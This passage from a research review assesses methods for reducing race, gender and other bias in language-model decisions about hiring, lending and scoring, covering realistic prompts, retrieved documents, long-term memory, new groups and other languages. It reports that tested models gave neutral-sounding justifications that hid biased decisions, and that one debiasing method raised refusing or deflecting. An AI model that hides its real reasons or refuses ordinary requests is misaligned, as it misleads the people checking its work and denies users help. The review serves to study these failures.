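| WIKIBIAS | WIKIBIAS | 53.81 | 49.77 | 53.49 |
| WIKIBIAS | ANUBIS | 3.15 | 3.26 | 3.05 |

Roy and colleagues conclude from the second row that PPO generalizes better than supervised training. In the other direction, from WIKIBIAS to ANUBIS, the three methods hardly differ. The high score may not indicate less bias. Many reference rewrites in WIKIBIAS keep most of the original sentence, and the researchers point out that this includes some of its biased wording. A model can therefore score well by changing very little. This could also explain why models trained on ANUBIS beat those trained on WIKIBIAS on WIKIBIAS's own test when trained with supervised learning or PPO, though not with DPO.

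The Fairness Reward Model is stronger evidence that training in one domain can help in another, since it was trained on question answering and narrowed gaps in predictions about reoffending. But it reweights finished answers and does not change the policy.

These training studies provide only slight, indirect evidence about lending. DiscrimEval includes loan decisions, but Demir and colleagues averaged the gaps over all 70 scenarios. A method that reduced bias in job decisions but increased it in mortgage decisions could have the same average as one that did nothing. Poulain's medical fine-tuning and Nam and Demszky's work on teachers involved no loan decisions.

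There is slightly more evidence on transfer to recommendation. Demir's group tested prompts such as requests for gift ideas, for which either a tailored or a neutral answer is acceptable. These prompts were not in the training data, yet models trained with the fairness objectives scored higher on them than models trained with plain GRPO. However, the prompts stated race or gender, and the judges assessed the writing without comparing what each person would receive. AutoRefine used a recommender's output as its reward, but it trained a model that rewrites job advertisements, not the recommender itself.

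To test transfer to lending directly, a developer could train the model on hiring pairs with names, then put the same names in loan applications and ask the same Yes/No question. A recommendation test should come second because it would also have to change the answer format. If the gap stayed closed for loans but reopened for recommendations, the developer would know to look at the format.

### Realistic hiring prompts

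A fix can also fail within hiring when the prompt becomes more realistic. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that four instructions against discrimination kept race and gender gaps small in simple résumé tests. They then added an employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from a public careers page, or told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Differences in interview rates then reached 12 percentage points, even with the same instructions. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Wherever a gap appeared, it favored Black and female candidates.

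Telling a model to accept only the top 10% of candidates may partly reveal a gap that was already there. When a model accepts nearly everyone, as with GPT-3.5-turbo's callbacks, a log-odds gap looks small in percentage points, and a stricter instruction would make the same gap look larger. DPO with equal labels could leave such a gap, so a selective prompt is a good test for it. Company details could work differently, because careers pages, for example, often praise diversity, which might prompt a model to favor certain groups.

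The models justified biased decisions in neutral terms, so their written reasoning did not reveal the gaps. This is a problem for any reward or filter that looks for openly biased reasoning.

Karvonen and Marks then tried editing the activations of open-weight models. For race and gender separately, they averaged the activations at each layer for texts associated with each of two groups. They used the difference between the averages, scaled by how much each activation normally varies, as the direction for race or gender. Whenever the model ran, they moved its activations along that direction to the midpoint between the groups and left other directions unchanged. If the two groups averaged 3 and 1 along the race direction, the edit would set every applicant's value to 2. Setting the value to zero instead made some models, such as Gemma 3, unable to give valid answers.

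The directions came from Tamkin's synthetic decision prompts, but the tests used real IT résumés with the added company details. Gaps were typically below one percentage point and always below 2.5. The average acceptance rate in previously unbiased settings changed by at most 1.8 points. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a percent in Gemma 2 and Mistral, and by 1% to 3.7% in Gemma 3.

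This transferred much better than the instructions did, which suggests that the models represent race and gender in similar ways across quite different prompts. Training that changed how models use those representations in decisions might therefore transfer too. But Karvonen and Marks report that in earlier work, another team erased race-related information from two smaller models. This reduced bias by about half, but the effect carried over poorly to new prompt templates.

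They also tested an implicit cue by removing identifying details from résumés and adding membership of a college's alumni technology network. In the matched versions, Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, replaced Georgetown and Emory. The models became biased here as well, and editing the race direction reduced the gap. The researchers take this reduction as their strongest evidence that the colleges affected decisions by suggesting race. But a direction learned from racial labels and names may also contain information about class or prestige, so the result doesn't fully separate the effect of race from theirs. Morehouse is also a men's college, which adds a gender cue.

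Developers could use these results as a standard for a trained fix. They could train on the simple prompts, test on the realistic ones, and check whether the remaining gaps stay below 2.5 points without a larger change in acceptance rates or general ability. A trained model would not need an edit each time it runs. The edited model would also need the word-association check described earlier, because flattening the race direction risks race blindness.

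### Retrieved documents

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents and adds the closest matches to the prompt. A hiring assistant might retrieve old interview notes, some of which could be prejudiced. In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) tested whether DPO protects a model in this situation. They trained three models on GenderAlign, a set of 8,000 dialogues with less biased and more biased responses, then asked them BBQ's gender questions with ten sentences retrieved from a collection of stereotypes such as "women don't know how to drive".

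This test changes the format from dialogue to multiple choice, adds a hostile context, and states each person's gender. The bias score is the percentage of answers to ambiguous questions that follow the stereotype minus the percentage that reverse it, so zero is ideal. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how much the documents raised the score.

| Model | No documents, before and after DPO | Stereotyped documents, before and after DPO | Rise due to documents, before and after DPO |
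|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.02 to 6.25 | 24.01 to 21.68 | 13.99 to 15.43 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.65 to 3.42 | 14.68 to 10.06 | 9.03 to 6.64 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −2.38 to −1.78 | 4.61 to 3.32 | 6.99 to 5.10 |

DPO lowered the bias scores with documents in all three models, but each trained model with documents was still further from zero than its untrained version without them. In Qwen2.5 7B, the documents had a slightly larger effect after training, so the improvement came entirely from a lower score without documents. Zhang and colleagues call DPO a robust way to reduce bias, which is a stronger claim than the table supports.

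Prompting did worse. A two-stage prompt that first hid the gender words cut Qwen2.5 7B's score from 10.02 to 0.69 without documents, but the score was 23.0 with them. Asking GPT-3.5 to summarize the documents neutrally before the model saw them reduced the score with documents to 18.3, a larger improvement than DPO's. Cleaning the context can help more than training on dialogues without such context. The documents in this test were unusually bad, and a real employer's files would probably have a smaller effect.

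### Memory

An assistant with long-term memory makes each decision in the context of what it has stored. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, simulated 100 interactions between a user and an assistant. Most were ordinary academic questions, but up to 30% also contained a prejudiced remark, such as a complaint that blamed a setback on some group. Every 20 interactions, the researchers tested the assistant on scenarios that required a score from 0 to 100, such as a salary percentile or a credit rating. The full set has 3,776 scenarios in nine areas, including race, age and disability. The researchers varied only the stated group, and the assistant could consult its memory during the tests but could not store them in it.

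The study measured bias as the standard deviation of the groups' average scores, which for two groups is half the difference between them. Among the six models tested with three memory systems, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash changed little over time, while most of the open-weight models became more biased. Llama 3.2 3B was an exception, possibly because it made less use of what it retrieved. With the Mem0 memory system and the highest rate of prejudiced remarks, DeepSeek-V3.1's bias rose by 5.65, equivalent to widening a two-group difference by about 11 points.

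Prejudiced remarks about one group also affected decisions about others. When the remarks concerned a single area, bias increased in about 70% of comparisons with the other areas. Remarks that poor people are unreliable, for instance, often led to larger penalties for racial minorities in hiring. Remarks about age tended to reduce other biases, which Ma and colleagues attribute to a narrow focus on efficiency. The 70% figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because random changes would produce increases in about half of comparisons even if memory had no effect across areas.

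None of these models received training against the effect. A fixed instruction to ignore biased history cut the rise by only 4% in DeepSeek-V3.1 and 15% in Claude Haiku 3 with the LangMem memory system. When a separate copy of DeepSeek inspected retrieved memories and labeled any prejudice, the rise shrank by about 55% in both. When Llama 3.2 3B did the labeling instead, the bias mostly stayed the same or grew.

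Consistency training is a natural candidate for both retrieval and memory, because the developer can make the clean prompt it requires just by leaving out the prejudiced note. The training set would also need notes that should change the answer, such as a record that an applicant's license has expired. Otherwise the model could learn to ignore its memory altogether.

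## Transfer to other groups, cues and languages

Training that makes a model treat applicants named Emily and Lakisha equally may not help an applicant who is disabled, writes in dialect or applies in Dutch. In the hiring study by Wang, Shen and Thaler, post-training increased the advantages of women and Black candidates but also the penalty for disabled candidates. No developer can build matched pairs for every group, cue and language, so the value of this training depends largely on how well it generalizes from a few of them to the rest.

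### Groups left out of training

In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) trained models on examples about gender and then measured the models' bias about other groups. They adapted five exercises that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people, such as imagining someone who contradicts a stereotype. Each training example pairs a biased statement with a response that works through one exercise in three steps. In one example, a company refuses to promote non-binary employees. The response identifies the stereotype, introduces an imaginary, respected non-binary leader called Zephyr, and describes Zephyr's achievements.

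The researchers fine-tuned each model on 480 examples, mostly of this kind. Separately, they had models answer a question and then revise their own answer by following one of the exercises. Their main result is that bias about groups outside the training data fell by up to 14.8, but they describe this figure as a percentage in the abstract and as percentage points in the introduction. Lowering a bias score from 20 to 17, for example, is a 15% reduction but only three points.

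The introduction attributes the result to the two configurations that include revision, one with training and one without, but does not specify which produced it. Revision alone is a prompting method that leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a gain from it would not be transfer from training on gender.

Results from models trained on all nine kinds of group suggest that revision accounted for most of the improvement. The table shows results on CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark that measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a matching sentence that reverses the stereotype. An unbiased model would do so 50% of the time, and each cell shows how many percentage points closer to 50% the model moved.

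| Model | Training alone | Revision alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 11.75 | 14.98 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.07 | 14.97 | 12.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.61 | 15.39 | 14.36 |

Of the 18 results for training alone across the three models and all the benchmarks, two were clear improvements, one was a clear deterioration, and 15 had 95% intervals that included zero. Adding training to revision helped the smallest model on most benchmarks but usually reduced revision's benefit in the two larger models.

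Some of the improvement from revision also involved overcorrection. On StereoSet, a similar benchmark with an ideal of 50%, Llama 3.1 8B preferred the stereotyped sentence 58.3% of the time before training and revision and 43.9% afterwards. This counts as less bias because the score measures only the distance from 50%, which fell from 8.3 points to 6.1. In a writing test, the same model's average score for refusing or deflecting also rose from 0.10 to more than 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 2.

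*Debias It Yourself* is weak evidence that training on one group reduces bias toward others, because it used supervised fine-tuning rather than preference training, named the groups explicitly, and scored the models on bias benchmarks instead of decisions about people.

Preference training has had mixed results with new groups. Nam and Demszky used no demographic statements when training with their version of DPO. The effect of such statements still shrank in three of their four models, but it grew in the fourth. In *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) ran DPO on Allam's dataset about gender, race and religion. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions about six kinds of group, of which only gender had been in the training data. Gender bias fell somewhat in English and Spanish, but DPO reduced bias less overall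 than supervised fine-tuning on Panda, a much larger dataset.

The Panda dataset covers three kinds of bias, including age and gender. In English, training on it reduced only age and gender bias. In Dutch, Spanish and Turkish, most of the other biases also fell. Some of this wider effect may come from damage to the model. Training on Panda sharply reduced the model's ability to answer questions in languages other than English, and a model that chooses more randomly will show less bias of every kind.

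There seems to be no published reinforcement learning study that trains on one group and tests decisions about another. Demir and colleagues trained on race and gender together, so their results can't show whether training on only one would have been enough to reduce both biases.

The closest test of transfer in decisions is in *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026), which studies programs written by a model and uses Probedebias, a method that isn't preference training. The researchers applied Probedebias without retraining to new tasks, such as allocating housing or public benefits, and new attributes, including religion and marital status. The bias ratio fell from 60.0% to 54.4%, and the programs became slightly better at using relevant information. If the 320 programs in each condition were independent, the standard error of the fall would be about 3.9 points,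 so the fall could easily be due to chance. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the model wrote ten programs for each of 32 tasks.

### Combinations of groups

A model can treat two groups equally on average and still discriminate against people who belong to both. Suppose it gives identical applications these log-odds of "Yes":

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 0.6 | 0.2 |
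| White applicants | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Black and White applicants both average 0.4, as do women and men, so separate tests of race and gender would find no gap. But Black women average 0.4 higher than White women, and Black men average 0.4 lower than White men. *HInter* (2025), a testing tool that searches for hidden cases like these, found some in GPT-3.5's judgments of whether movie reviews were positive or negative.

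Training can correct this pattern if each matched pair changes only race, keeps gender fixed, and contributes its own gap to the loss. A reward based on the average race gap would not correct it, because that average is already zero. The developer also needs several scenarios for each combination of attributes, because context can affect whether bias appears. In *Intersectional Bias in Japanese Large Language Models from a Contextualized Perspective*, Yanaka, He and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and Swallow, a Japanese model, on questions about people with two social attributes, and the same combination produced biased answers in some contexts and not in others.

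### From stated attributes to implicit cues

Much of the training data for reducing bias states the person's group, but real applications often give only hints, such as a name. Demir and colleagues found an improvement with names on the question-answering benchmark BBQ, but their published decision results cover only stated groups. Their study therefore doesn't show whether training on stated groups carries over to decisions where a name only hints at the group.

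Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, compared the decisions GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o made when a prompt stated a person's gender and background with those they made when it suggested them with a name. They did not train the models. Working with UWV, the Dutch government's employment agency, they adapted DiscrimEval's 70 questions and asked them in English and Dutch. The table shows how much each attribute changed the log-odds of "Yes", compared with a European American or a man.

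| Model and language | African American: stated | African American: name | Female: stated | Female: name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, English | 0.157 | 0.055 | 0.194 | 0.043 |
| GPT-3.5, Dutch | 0.380 | 0.059 | 0.274 | 0.140 |
| GPT-4o, English | 0.327 | 0.157 | 0.107 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o, Dutch | 0.407 | 0.051 | 0.094 | 0.016 |

Names had a smaller effect than labels in all eight comparisons. This may be partly because the names were weak cues, as DiscrimEval's original names were. Huijzer and Chen used only four names for each combination of gender and background, and GPT-4o suggested them.

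One study tested whether instructions alone could reduce the gaps. The best prompt told the model to ignore demographics, act as an unbiased expert, and follow set steps to make the decision. It narrowed the gap between the most and least favored groups by about 27%. The average reduction across all the instructions was 14.57% when the group was stated and 8.92% when a name implied it. An instruction to ignore race may work less well when the model has to infer race from a name. Training on stated groups could have the same weakness, but the study didn't test that.

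Transfer from labels to names could also do harm. If training lowered GPT-4o's log-odds of "Yes" by 0.407 for anyone the model recognizes as African American in a Dutch prompt, it would close the gap for stated groups. But the gap for names was only 0.051, so the same change would put people with African American names 0.356 behind. Training could instead teach the model to ignore race however the prompt conveys it, which would close both gaps. A test that covers only stated groups can't distinguish between these outcomes.

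Debiasing can also have opposite effects on stated stereotypes and on associations. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2025) tested the Auto-Debias method on BERT, an older type of language model. In the English version, bias fell on CrowS-Pairs but rose on a test of associations. The reverse happened in a multilingual version tested on English. These models are small and don't make decisions about people, but the result is a good reason to measure both kinds of bias.

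### Building a test with a new cue

A developer could test whether a fix transfers to new cues by writing several versions of each application, one that states the applicant's group and others that suggest it through a name, a club or a dialect. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) does something similar, but only evaluates models and doesn't train them. It presents the same decisions with the group stated, suggested by a name, or left for the model to work out from a logic puzzle.

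The wording also needs to vary when a group is stated explicitly. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) uses 23 descriptions, from "Black" to "an American Black male". Its main finding is that a study's conclusions can depend on the cue it uses.

There is no established list of first names that suggest both a race and a non-binary gender, so *Moral Safety in LLMs* uses names that are unisex within each tradition, such as Riley, Amari and Noor. If these names changed a model's decisions, the effect would be hard to interpret, because many people called Riley are men or women.

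The test also needs versions that replace the cue with neutral details. In *ImplicitBBQ*, the open-weight models answered with 93% to 100% accuracy when the prompts contained neutral characteristics or none, so the prompt format is unlikely to have caused the bias.

To test transfer between cues, the developer trains on one kind of cue, such as names, and holds out another, such as dialect, along with some decision templates. The developer can then test names in new templates, dialect in familiar templates, and dialect in new templates. If the model fails only on dialect in new templates, it has trouble with the combination rather than with dialect alone.

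Suppose training on names reduces the average gap from 0.40 to 0.04 for names and from 0.30 to 0.21 for dialect. It has closed 90% of the gap for names and 30% of the gap for dialect, so a third of the proportional reduction carried over. These percentages become unreliable when the original gap is close to zero, as it was for many of the names in the Dutch study. The developer should then compare the size and sign of the gaps directly.

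Two more checks would help explain the result. Training a second model on the same applications without any cues would show how much of the improvement came from the extra training, as Chua's control model did. The developer should also ask the trained model to guess each person's group, as the studies in Singapore and Sydney did. If the model could identify Lakisha's likely race before training but not afterwards, the gap may have closed because the model stopped recognising race.

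### English-only training against toxicity

The early evidence on preference training across languages concerns toxic text, such as insults and threats. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained six models with DPO on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic continuation and a preferred harmless one. They tested the models in 17 languages on about 1,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. The models wrote 25 continuations for each prompt, and an automatic classifier scored the toxicity of each continuation.

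mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, wrote at least one toxic continuation for 46.8% of prompts before training and 3.9% after. The rate for Llama 3 8B fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers trained less than 2% of those models' parameters.

To explain the transfer, Li and colleagues examined the neurons in mGPT, each of which makes certain words more likely when active. They trained a classifier on English comments to find the direction in the model's activations that corresponds to toxicity, then picked the 100 neurons whose outputs were closest to that direction. Of these, 36 were active when the model responded to toxic English prompts. Some of them promoted words for the same idea in several languages, including words about sex in English, Russian and Spanish.

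Reducing the activity of those 36 neurons, out of 196,608, lowered average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. DPO on English text also made the neurons less active in all 17. The same neurons contributed to toxic text in every language, so the model didn't need separate training in each one.

Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data. The researchers also measured how similar the model's representations of each language were to those of English, by testing whether they could be used to match sentences with their translations. Accuracy on this test had a correlation of 0.73 with the percentage fall in toxicity. The four languages also differ from English in other ways, so the amount of data may not fully explain the smaller falls.

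### Bias training in other languages

Neplenbroek's study compared training models to be less toxic with training them to be less biased. The researchers fine-tuned four multilingual or English-centered chat models on English data, along with their base versions where available, and tested them in up to 20 languages. DPO reduced toxicity in all four chat models, but it reduced bias on every benchmark only in the two Aya models, which their developer deliberately trained on 23 languages. It also reduced bias more effectively in English than in the other languages. The bias dataset had only about 1,100 examples, compared with 25,000 for toxicity, and the researchers think a larger one might have worked as well.

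They also tested whether the amount of text in a language predicts transfer, using its share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Languages with more text benefited more from toxicity training, with correlations between 0.4 and 0.6 in absolute value for every model except the Aya ones. For bias, the relationship was significant in only one model. The bias test covered just eight languages besides English, so it could easily have missed a real relationship. Even so, the evidence that pretraining data governs transfer is much stronger for toxicity than for bias.

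Whenever either kind of training transferred, at least one measure of the model's language ability got worse. In one example, Llama 3.1 stopped producing toxic text in response to a German prompt but also stopped writing in German. Li's group found little loss of ability, but they checked only one model on standard tests in four languages. An employer would find it harder to notice that a model had become worse at understanding Dutch résumés than that it answered a Dutch question in English, so developers should test accuracy in each language after training.

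Later studies use other methods, again with mixed results. *Open-DeBias* (2025) trained small added modules on some categories of the English BBQ and tested them on a Korean version, including categories left out of training. Accuracy on ambiguous questions ranged from 62% for religion to 100% for gender identity and sexual orientation. This tests transfer to new groups and a new language at once, but such transfer is easier on BBQ than in hiring, because a model that learns to answer "not enough information" to every ambiguous question gets them all right without learning anything about the groups.

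Two other studies edited the models' internal representations. In *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space* (2025), edits based on English slightly reduced bias in other languages, and worked better after the researchers mapped the representations into a space shared by the languages. In *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure* (2025), transfer from English increased bias in one case. The researchers used an existing method to erase information about age from a multilingual BERT model that detects hate speech. On Spanish text, the gap between age groups grew from 12.9 to 15.0 when they learned the edit from English, and fell to 12.4 when they learned it from Spanish. In tests on race, the researchers' own method, which combines five datasets, reduced bias more consistently than methods based on one language.

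### Why biased decisions may be harder to transfer

A toxic sentence is toxic whoever it describes, and a classifier can usually detect it from the words alone. Training can therefore reduce toxicity by making certain words less likely, and mGPT used many of the same neurons for those words in different languages. A biased decision, by contrast, may contain only the word "No", or "Nee" in Dutch, and the bias appears only when someone compares the answers for two people. Making "Nee" less likely for everyone can leave the gap between them unchanged.

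For English training to reduce bias in Dutch, it has to change how a cue affects the answer, and the model has to connect the Dutch cue with the same group. This seems plausible for stated groups. Huijzer and Chen found broadly similar patterns in the two languages, favoring women, younger people and African Americans, which may mean the model uses similar representations in both. But the advantage for stated African Americans was larger in Dutch in both models. If English training lowered the log-odds by the same amount in both languages, closing GPT-4o's English gap of 0.327 would leave a Dutch gap of 0.080.

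Translating the prompts can change the decisions as well as the gap between groups. When the prompts stated the person's group, GPT-3.5's average probability of "Yes" was 53% in English and 79% in Dutch. This difference makes gaps in percentage points hard to compare across languages. The study's largest gap, 19.48 points in GPT-4o's Dutch answers, comes from only ten of the 70 questions, because the researchers excluded questions where the model was nearly certain.

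### Local groups and local names

The groups that matter also differ between countries. In Dutch, GPT-3.5's log-odds for people described as Turkish were 0.192 below those for European Americans but only 0.060 below those for people described as Dutch. An employer in the Netherlands would care more about the comparison with Dutch applicants. GPT-3.5 also favored African Americans but disadvantaged Turkish people, so a correction that lowered every minority group's scores would disadvantage Turkish people further.

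The gender a name suggests can vary by country. Jan, for example, is a man's name in the Netherlands but usually a woman's in English-speaking countries. Pronoun swaps don't work in Turkish, which uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she". In Arabic, verbs and adjectives can also change with a person's gender, so a developer who wants a matched pair may have to change many words and then check that nothing else about the person has changed. *From Measurement to Mitigation* reports that a debiasing method that worked on English models was much less effective on Maltese ones, a difference the researchers attribute to the complexity of the language.

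Translating an English test therefore isn't enough. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) machine-translated English questions and word lists into Chinese, Arabic, Spanish and French with DeepL. Using the same items makes results easier to compare across languages, but the stereotypes still come mainly from the United States. Neplenbroek and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their benchmarks.

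A developer who trained a model on English hiring pairs could test it in Dutch in two stages. The first would use the same groups as the training data, described in Dutch. The second would use groups that face discrimination in the Netherlands, with names that Dutch people have checked. If the gap between groups closed only in the first stage, the training would have carried over to a new language but not to new groups and names.
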